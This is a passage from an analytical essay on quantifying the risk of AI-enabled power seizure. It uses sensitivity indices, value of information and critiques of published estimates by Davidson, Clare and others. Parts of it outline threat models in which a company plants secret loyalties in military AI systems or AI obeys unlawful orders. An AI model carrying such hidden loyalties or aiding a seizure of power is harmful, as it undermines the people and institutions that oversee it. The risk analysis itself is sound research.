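| m | 22% | 17% | 28% |
| W | 11% | 9% | 15% |
| f | 8% | 6% | 10% |

The order is unchanged, but the first-order shares now add up to 83%. The other 17% comes from interactions, because a high m raises P by more when λ is also high. The interaction share would be larger if P did not saturate. For H, which has no upper limit, interactions cause about 70% of the variance.

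An input can be very uncertain in ratio terms but contribute little to the uncertainty in P if most of its uncertainty is among values that all give a P close to zero. The Jeffreys prior for an American record with no seizure is an example, as it is in the tornado diagram. When λ is drawn from that distribution, it accounts for 78% of the variance in ln H but only 39% of the variance in P.

Saturation has the same effect when P is close to 100%. Suppose H is 3, so that P is 95%. An input that might make H up to twenty times larger can raise P by only 5 points, while one that might make H up to four times smaller can lower P by 42 points, to 53%. The second input matters far more to the result, even though its uncertainty is much smaller as a ratio.

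The choice of output can also change the shares. Razavi and colleagues point out that an analysis of the chance of crossing a threshold gives different results from one of a central value. When the output is whether P exceeds 8%, λ's first-order share falls to 40% and m's to 14%, and interactions account for about a third of the variance.

The rule fails most clearly if AI adds a risk of its own to the historical one, so that H = (λ + a)W. If the added hazard, a, is 2% a year, raising λ from 0.03% to 3% multiplies H by only 2.5. With λ varying over that range and a uncertain by a factor of five either way, λ accounts for about 7% of the log-variance, a for 60% and W for a third. If λ varies only between 0.1% and 0.9%, its share is below 1%.

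### Correlated inputs

The shares so far assume that the inputs are independent. If a shorter transition brings a higher yearly risk, m and W are negatively correlated. With a correlation of ρ, the variance of their combined effect is

Var = σ_m² + σ_W² + 2ρσ_mσ_W

where σ_m and σ_W are the standard deviations of their effects on ln H, 0.86 and 0.61. At ρ = −0.7, the last term is −0.74, so the total log-variance falls from about 3.3 to 2.6. The result is less uncertain because errors in m and W partly cancel.

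But dividing each input's own log-variance by the new total gives shares that add up to 128%. The formal indices also behave oddly, as Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, show for simple models. The variance no longer splits in a unique way, and an input's first-order index can exceed its total index. Their formulas give these results for the base case:

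| Input | First-order | Total | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| m | 7% | 15% | 11% |
| W | 0% | 7% | 4% |
| f | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Both the first-order and total indices are needed to describe how important W is. Its first-order index is practically zero because learning only that the window is long would tell the analyst almost nothing about H. A long window also suggests a low m, and at this correlation the two effects offset each other. The total index is 7% because W still matters to someone who already knows m.

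One remedy is to treat m and W as a single input. The grouped index has the same formula as the first-order one, except that the analyst fixes both inputs together. The pair's share is 15%, λ's is 76% and f's is 10%, which again add up to 100% apart from rounding. Grouping is often sensible for the power-seizure model, since an analyst who believes in the correlation is really uncertain about one thing, the total danger in the transition. Iooss and Prieur consider grouping unsatisfactory as a general solution because the analyst may still need a figure for each input.

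Shapley effects divide the variance of the result among the inputs, using a rule from game theory for dividing a coalition's gains among its members. The analyst imagines learning the inputs one after another, records how much of the variance each new input explains, and averages over every possible order. If m comes before W, m explains 7% and W adds another 7%. If W comes first, it explains nothing and m then adds 15%. The averages are 11% for m and 4% for W. The positions of λ and f make no difference, because they are independent of everything else. Shapley effects are never negative and always add up to 100%. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) explains that when the inputs are independent, each keeps its own first-order share and gets an equal part of every interaction it takes part in.

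A drawback of the method, however, is that an input that does not appear in the formula can receive a share of the variance if it is correlated with one that does. In Iooss and Prieur's example, the result equals one input, and a second, unused input receives ρ²/2 of the variance, or 24.5% when the correlation ρ is 0.7. Similarly, the start date of the AI transition has no effect on the probability over the whole window, but it would have a positive Shapley effect if early transitions also tended to be short.

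### Structural choices compared with parameters

None of these shares measures the effect of the model's form. If each random draw also selects a version of the formula, that choice becomes another input with its own share. Razavi and colleagues allow for inputs of this kind in a sensitivity analysis. Portone, White and Hart (2025), in *Quantifying model prediction sensitivity to model-form uncertainty*, take a more flexible approach. They replace a doubtful assumption with a modified version that has uncertain parameters, then calculate one grouped Sobol index for those parameters. This index measures the assumption's influence on the same scale as the ordinary inputs. Calculating it requires no data on the outcome, which is essential here.

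Suppose a switch chooses between the multiplicative and additive forms with equal probability, and the analyst knows λ to within a factor of three either way. In the base-case country, with a λ of about 0.3%, the switch accounts for only 2% of the variance in ln H, because the two forms happen to give similar typical results there. For a stable democracy with a λ of about 0.03%, where the typical results differ about twelvefold, the switch accounts for half of the variance. W has the next largest first-order share, at 12%, and m has 6%.

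The switch's share of the variance also depends on the weights. A two-way choice adds the most variance when the analyst weights both options equally, and the switch's share falls to about a quarter when the multiplicative form gets 90% of the weight.

Persistence, meaning whether the hazard stays high after the window closes, matters only for estimates that run past the window. Over 20 years, if the hazard is equally likely to return to its old level or stay ten times higher, that uncertainty adds 0.51 to the log-variance. Uncertainty about the multiplier m adds 0.31 if the hazard returns to its old level and 0.92 if it stays m times higher, so persistence matters about as much as the multiplier.

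Analysts should report results for different definitions of "power seizure" side by side rather than average them. It makes sense to assign probabilities to whether AI multiplies or adds to the old risk, because nobody knows which is true. Choosing to define power seizure as a fall below Polity's threshold or as the loss of Freedom House's "free" rating is instead a decision about what to ask. In the base case, the two definitions give 1.1% and 15%. A simulation that chose between them at random would report about 8%, which is the probability of neither event.

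In the climate economics paper *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024) collected 1,823 estimates, from 147 studies, of the harm done by one extra tonne of carbon dioxide, and analysed the variance of the estimates' logarithms. Discounting was the largest source, at 25% of the explained variance. But discounting and the parameters of the damage function together accounted for only 35%, and most of the rest came from the structure of the models. Whether climate damage persists by slowing economic growth accounted for 13%, about twice as much as the damage-function parameters. These shares depend on which variations researchers chose to publish, and the experts Moore and colleagues surveyed thought researchers had tried too few model structures.

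Forecasts about AI also depend on how the model is structured. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in December 2025, the predicted date for the full automation of coding moved about three to five years later, largely because the new version assumed less acceleration of AI research before that point. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) examines a model in which several layers of protection stand between humanity and destruction by AI, and argues that the relationships between the layers make destruction more likely than someone with no reason to favour any outcome might expect.

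### The most uncertain input and the one most worth researching

λ accounts for the largest share of the variance, but that would make it the top research priority only if we could learn more about it and the answer would change what somebody does.

Decision analysts measure how much an input matters to a decision by its value of information. The expected value of partial perfect information is the average gain from learning an input's true value before choosing. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) proves that this value, divided by the value of knowing every input, equals the input's first-order Sobol index when the loss from a wrong decision grows with the square of the error. For other kinds of decision, the two measures can differ widely.

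Their main example is a choice between three protection systems that cost €13 million, €15 million and €17 million, each of uncertain strength. On current knowledge, the middle one is best. Its strength affects the owner's expected losses, but learning it exactly is worth only €81,000. If the owner buys the middle system, the strength of the cheapest has no effect on those losses, yet learning it is worth €459,000 because the cheapest might turn out to be strong enough. A variance analysis of the expected losses with the middle system in place would give the cheapest system's strength a share of zero.

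Safeguards that would halve the probability P of a power seizure, and that cost 5% of the harm a seizure would do, are worth buying if P is above 10%. The Monte Carlo mean is 19%, so a government offered such safeguards should buy them. If it first learned λ exactly, it would change its mind in about 41% of cases. The corresponding figures are 20% for m, 9% for W and 4% for f. Knowing λ would be worth about 1% of the harm from a seizure, and knowing m about 0.3%. In this example, the inputs rank in the same order as they do by variance share.

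If the safeguards cost a tenth as much, they would be worth buying whenever P is above 1%. Even with λ at 0.03%, the bottom of its range, the average probability is 1.6%. Varying any single input within its range would not change the decision, so research on any one of them has almost no value to this government, although λ still causes most of the spread.

These values assume perfect knowledge, which nobody will have. A more realistic measure is the expected value of sample information, which *Value of Information* (2017) defines as the expected reduction in loss from collecting a particular set of data. Straub and colleagues show that it rises towards the value of perfect information as data accumulate. For one country's λ, collecting enough data to approach that value would take centuries. Ten more years without a seizure would lower the Jeffreys estimate for the United States only from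 0.21% to 0.20% a year. Pooling data from similar countries helps more, but researchers have already used most of the historical record.

Evidence about m and f could arrive faster. Armies' purchases will show whether machines are replacing the soldiers whose refusal to obey unlawful orders now protects governments, and tests can show whether military AI systems obey such orders. This evidence would also help settle whether AI opens a new route to power. An input that accounts for less of the variance can therefore be the better one to research.

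A future event can be informative in the same way. In *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), eight skilled forecasters estimated how much the answers to various questions would change their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Each question's score combines the size of the change with the likelihood of each answer, so a shocking event that almost certainly won't happen scores low. One of the two most informative questions was whether, by 2030, AI systems would do something like stop 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or freeze the assets of 1% of its population for over a year. Events of this kind would also bear on m. However, eight people is a small sample, and the study measured changes in belief about extinction, not which decisions those changes would affect.

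## Published estimates and the assumptions behind them

Published estimates of AI-enabled power seizure and related outcomes range from about 0.3% to 25%. Much of that spread arises because the forecasts cover different outcomes, from a coup in one country to a tyranny that rules the world for a thousand years. The forecasters used judgement or broke the outcome into a chain of steps, rather than using a historical rate. An analyst can still solve the working formula for the multiplier that an estimate implies.

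### What each estimate measures

Davidson has given two estimates in interviews. In one, on AXRP, he put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, without specifying a time period, and called the figure "very made up". He began with developments he thought fairly likely: a handful of companies will build superintelligent AI, few checks will constrain their chief executives, and those executives will want somewhat more power. He was more doubtful about two further steps, and suggested a probability of about 40% for each. Someone would have to do something egregious, such as planting a secret loyalty, before the world had put checks in place, and the plan would then have to work technically.

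Two steps of 40% multiply to 16%. For the total to be 10%, the fairly likely developments must have a joint probability of about 62%, although Davidson did not state this figure.

The other interview was for the Future of Life Institute's podcast, and The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* reproduces it. When the host asked about the next 30 years, Davidson guessed about 10% for the United States, and around 2% if existing political trends continued without AI. He gave no number for the next five years, but said he would see no risk over so short a period without the possibility that AI automates AI research within about three years and reaches superintelligence soon afterwards.

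*Risks of stable totalitarianism* (Clare, 2024), a profile for 80,000 Hours, considers a much more demanding outcome, a totalitarian regime that lasts for millennia or forever. Clare puts the risk over roughly the next century at about 0.3%, the product of three probabilities: a 25% chance that technology makes such a regime possible, a 25% chance that some leader or group then tries to establish one, and a 5% chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed.

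Clare also quotes a 2008 estimate by the economist Bryan Caplan, who gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. Caplan's figure falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and rises to 25% if only one country is left. With cheap genetic screening for personality, the chance would be 3% if people kept their reproductive freedom and 10% if governments regulated the technology extensively. The overall 5% is an average across possible futures, so Caplan cannot have thought the chance of a single world state was above 20%, because a 20% chance of that future would already contribute the full 5%.

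The most recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey of AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public in May and June 2026. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, currently count as authoritarian on the Economist Intelligence Unit's index, and the median expert expected roughly the same number in 2040. But when the question assumed rapid progress, with AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian.

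| Forecaster | Outcome | Period | Method | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, on AXRP | AI-enabled coup in the United States | None given | Judgement, with two steps of about 40% | 10% |
| Davidson, on The Cognitive Revolution | AI-enabled coup in the United States | 30 years | Judgement | About 10% |
| Clare | Totalitarian rule that lasts for millennia | About a century | 25% × 25% × 5% | 0.3% |
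| Caplan | World totalitarian government that lasts a thousand years | Emerges within a thousand years | Judgement | 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Two or more of eight large democracies become authoritarian, given rapid AI progress | By 2040 | Median expert in a survey | About 25% |

Caplan's estimate is 5% over a thousand years, more than sixteen times Clare's 0.3% over a century. At a constant hazard, Caplan's estimate is equivalent to about 0.5% over a century, which is close to Clare's. A constant hazard is a doubtful assumption here, because Caplan and Clare both tie the danger to technologies or institutions that do not yet exist.

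Other outcomes fall outside the table because they need no coup. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* puts no number on the probability of a future in which a few people make all the important decisions, but calls it "high enough to be very concerning". It treats seizing a government as one possible step towards that future. A company might also become too rich for any government to constrain, or AI might leave most people unable to understand what was happening and organise against it. Rose Hadshar, a co-author of Forethought's report on coups, argued in an interview with Qureshi that extreme concentration could come without a coup or any dramatic end to democracy. A hazard model built on the history of coups would not cover such a case.

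### How large a multiplier 10% implies

A probability of 10% corresponds to a cumulative hazard, H, of −ln(0.9), or 0.105. Dividing H by λW gives the average multiplier over the period, which is the term 1 + (m − 1)f in the working formula. The table shows this multiplier for four starting rates. Treisman's rate comes from the survival of democracies. The Jeffreys and flat priors each give a rate from the American record, which contains no seizures. The fourth rate is Davidson's own 2% over 30 years, or 0.067% a year.

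| Starting rate | λ a year | Average multiplier for 10% over 5 years | Average multiplier for 10% over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treisman's estimate for 2016 | 0.033% | 63 | 10.5 |
| Davidson's 2% without AI | 0.067% | 31 | 5.2 |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.21% | 10 | 1.7 |
| Flat prior | 0.42% | 5 | 0.8 |

These values of m are averages over the whole period. If the AI effect grows linearly, m at full effect has to be nearly twice the average. For a 10% probability over five years, m at full effect would be 125 with Treisman's rate, 19 with the Jeffreys prior and 9 with the flat prior.

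The 0.8 in the last row means that the flat prior gives 11.9% over 30 years even with no AI effect. Anyone who combined that prior with Davidson's 10% would have to conclude that AI makes coups less likely, which Davidson plainly does not believe. The flat prior and Davidson's estimates assume different values of λ. His 2% is at least as informative as his 10% because it can be compared with the historical estimates. It implies a λ about twice Treisman's and a third of the Jeffreys estimate.

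Even with λ settled, the 5.2 for 30 years misrepresents Davidson's view, because it spreads the AI effect evenly over three decades. He expects the danger to arise and be decided within about four years, possibly without an election during that time. He thinks the danger could then pass, since AI systems throughout the government and the army could have orders to follow the law and report anyone who tries to break it. If the other 26 years carry only the historical hazard, they contribute 0.018 to H, leaving 0.088 for the four dangerous years. That is 2.2% a year, or 33 times the historical rate. A straight-line rise within those years would need an m of 64.

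Two other ambiguities could raise the multiplier further. Davidson did not say whether the 10% includes the 2%, and if the 10% is additional, the multiplier rises from 33 to 40. He may also have allowed for a chance that the dangerous period never arrives. If that chance is 50%, the risk if the period does arrive must be about 18% for the average to be 10%, and the multiplier during the four years is 67. So a forecaster who puts the risk at 2% without AI and 10% with it could mean a multiplier anywhere from 5 to over 60.

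An added hazard describes this view more naturally than a multiplier does. It would have to add 2.1 percentage points a year over the four years, almost the same as the 2% used earlier to illustrate a new route to power. If Davidson halves λ and keeps the same total increase in H, the addition stays at 2.1 points a year, but the multiplier nearly doubles.

The survey asked about eight countries together, so its answer has to be converted to a chance per country. If each country is equally likely to become authoritarian by 2040 and the eight outcomes are independent, a 25% chance of at least two implies about 12% per country. The same assumptions give a 6% chance of three or more, and the median expert's answer was 5%, so independence fits the forecasts surprisingly well. A 12% chance by 2040 is a hazard of about 0.9% a year, which is 27 times Treisman's American rate but only twice the flat-prior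 rate.

That comparison probably exaggerates the experts' view of AI. India is one of the eight, and Treisman's model would give a country with India's income a far higher λ than the United States. Like Treisman's data, the survey would also count gradual takeovers by elected parties.

### What a chain of steps hides

An earlier version of Clare's calculation gave about 1 in 30,000 (0.003%). This was the product of a 10% chance that someone invents an AI system giving its controller a decisive edge, a 3% chance that a totalitarian state gets there first (or that the first state to get there becomes totalitarian), and a 1% chance that this state can entrench its rule for ever. Without the last condition, the chance of a totalitarian regime with unprecedented power was 0.3%.

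The current estimate is also 0.3%, but it now covers the full outcome, including entrenchment, so the estimate for that outcome has risen about a hundredfold. 80,000 Hours says it updated the profile after readers responded to it. The middle step went from 3% to 25%, which accounts for nearly half of the rise on a logarithmic scale. That step originally required a totalitarian state but now covers any leader or group that tries. One reader of the old version had asked why the regime could not begin as a democracy or even a company.

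80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024) put the chance of stable totalitarianism at "much less than 1%", which could mean 0.003% or 0.3%.

Another critic thought the old calculation defined the outcome too narrowly. The critic agreed that a totalitarian regime was very unlikely to control the whole world for ever, but saw perhaps a more than 1% chance that one would permanently control a significant share of humanity's future and cause vast suffering. Autocracies produce roughly a fifth to a quarter of the world's output, and a naive extrapolation would give them a similar share of the future. The critic also doubted that other countries would unite against such a regime, since autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s.

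Clare's current profile does describe a route in which one large country entrenches its own regime, perhaps with technology it has bought or stolen. But the last step of the chain requires a decisive advantage over rivals, which such a country might not need. If entrenchment at home had, for illustration, a 20% chance of success instead of 5%, the same chain would give 1.25%. The critic and Clare could therefore agree about the technology, and about how many leaders would try to use it, and still reach estimates that differ by a factor of four.

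The number of steps matters as well as their definition. Davidson's 40% probability that a company's plan would work technically reflects doubts about whether the company could spread a secret loyalty into the army's systems and whether it could be sure that the AI was not secretly pursuing its own aims. If an analyst split these into two steps with equal probabilities, each would need about 63% to preserve the 40%. Someone who found both doubtful and gave each 50% would get 25%, which would reduce the estimate for the whole chain by more than a third even though nothing about the world had changed. The later probability should also assume that the earlier step has succeeded, which forecasters easily forget. For example, a developer skilled enough to spread a loyalty through hundreds of military systems is probably better than average at checking its own AI.

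Adding routes has the opposite effect. If the company route and the government route each need two steps of 40%, simple addition gives 32%, and allowing for the chance that both would succeed lowers it to 29%. If the routes share a step, such as a failure to put checks in place, the total is 0.4 × (1 − 0.6²), or 26%. Analysts will therefore tend to get a lower estimate from one route with many steps than from many short routes. Describing the problem from the defenders' side can also raise the estimate. If a country needs all four of its safeguards to hold, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding, the risk is 34%.

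A hazard model avoids these choices but leaves others implicit. A multiplier of 33 doesn't specify who would seize power or how, whereas readers can dispute the individual steps in Davidson's chain. The chain implies roughly a one-in-four chance that someone in the United States makes a serious attempt (62% × 40%), followed by a 40% chance that the attempt works. Most people would find it easier to judge whether one in four is too high than whether 33 is. But the chain has no dates, so the resulting 10% could apply to five years or thirty, and it includes no historical rate against which to check the answer.

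### Events that can happen in any order

Chains also assume that their steps occur in a fixed order, with nothing else intervening. A 2023 essay tested how much this assumption matters for a different outcome, a catastrophe in which humans lose control of AI. The essay, entered in the same contest as Bates's prize-winning "Dissolving" essay, used a similar chain of steps and answers from a survey of people interested in AI risk. The ordinary chain gave a 9.8% probability of catastrophe.

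The essay then modelled the chain as a race between an AI catastrophe, a solution to the problem of controlling AI, and an unrelated disaster, such as a nuclear war or a totalitarian takeover. Each simulation drew a time for each outcome from the survey answers and counted an AI catastrophe only if it came first. The essay held the probabilities of the steps at their averages, so that only the change of structure could affect the result. Over thousands of simulations, the estimate fell by about a third, to 6.7%.

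The reason is that about a fifth of the survey's respondents expected a solution before a catastrophe. The median date was between 2054 and 2057 for a catastrophe and 2060 for a solution, so the medians alone would imply that the solution always comes too late. Not all of the reduction was good news, because some of the probability moved to the unrelated disasters.

A similar race occurs in estimates of power seizure, between plotters and safeguards. Suppose AI has its full tenfold effect from the first day, so that the base-case country faces a hazard h of 3% a year. Over five years this gives 13.9%. Now suppose that safeguards which end the risk completely may arrive at any moment, at a rate s of 20% a year. The probability that a seizure happens within W years, before the safeguards arrive, is

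P = h/(h + s) × [1 − exp(−(h + s)W)]

With these numbers, the probability of a seizure is 8.9%, more than a third lower than before. It approaches 13% over an unlimited period, whereas without safeguards a seizure would eventually be certain. Davidson's expectation that the danger will pass is an assumption about s. An analyst who has already chosen W as the time until safeguards arrive would count the safeguards twice by also using the race formula.

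### Whether the numbers are too unreliable to use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on figures like these, though they specifically discuss the probability of human extinction. They say such forecasts cannot rest on comparable past events, a trusted theory or a forecaster's record. Axios makes the same point more briefly in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), saying there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

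Narayanan and Kapoor argue that good results on elections and wars are almost no evidence that a forecaster can tell a 1% risk from a negligible one. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. That forecaster could overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold, yet it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which of the two was better under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another. Some scoring rules also encourage high answers, because they impose an unlimited penalty for giving 0% to an event that then occurs.

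For power seizure, the objection is weaker for λ than for the multiplier m, because the record of coups can distinguish between some rates. If λ is 0.3% a year for a group of similar countries, the chance of seeing no seizure in 1,000 country-years is 5%, compared with 74% if λ is 0.03%. A thousand country-years without a seizure would therefore favour the lower rate by about fifteen to one. A similar test of m would need data from the window itself, and by then the estimate will be of little use.

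Davidson's 10% can also be criticized as more a feeling than a calculation. He gave it with no time period in one interview and for 30 years in another, and he gave about the same figure for a takeover by AI systems themselves. It is probably best to read it as "unlikely, but far from negligible". A multiplier of 33 derived from it is no more precise than the 10% itself.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised the separate question of whether a probability already accounts for efforts to prevent the event. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, the chance of extinction might be low because people would probably try to deflect it, but someone would still have to do the work. Clare acknowledges that the 5% for successful entrenchment is low partly because the rest of the world would resist, and suggests that readers might work on the problem to make sure it does.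 Davidson's 40% for an egregious act likewise allows for the chance that checks will exist by then. Neither figure shows how high the risk would be if everyone relied on somebody else to prevent it, which a government needs to know when choosing safeguards.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. Another reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that a good policy should also help if the risk turns out to be high. That seems right, although Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that anyone who wants to limit people's freedom has to justify it.

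Some decisions do not need a precise probability. The cheaper safeguards in the earlier example are worth buying whenever the risk is above 1%, so they would still be worthwhile if Davidson's 10% were five times too high. For the more expensive safeguards, which have a threshold of 10%, the objection is decisive, because none of these estimates is good enough to show whether the true risk is above or below 10%.

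A comparison between estimates can also be right when the estimates themselves are wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about a catastrophe in which AI contributes to the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If the experts exaggerate both risks by the same factor, the risk is still five times as high with rapid progress. They may have misjudged the ratio too, but they agreed that rapid progress is riskier because it leaves governments and the public less time to adapt.

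Ranking options by risk may not require numerical estimates. Davidson thinks a government AI project designed to prevent coups would be safer than the present arrangement, and on AXRP he added that several regulated companies would probably be safer still. He wants more than one developer partly so that each can inspect the others' systems for secret loyalties. Someone who puts the risk in the United States at 1% could accept this ranking as readily as someone who puts it at 30%.
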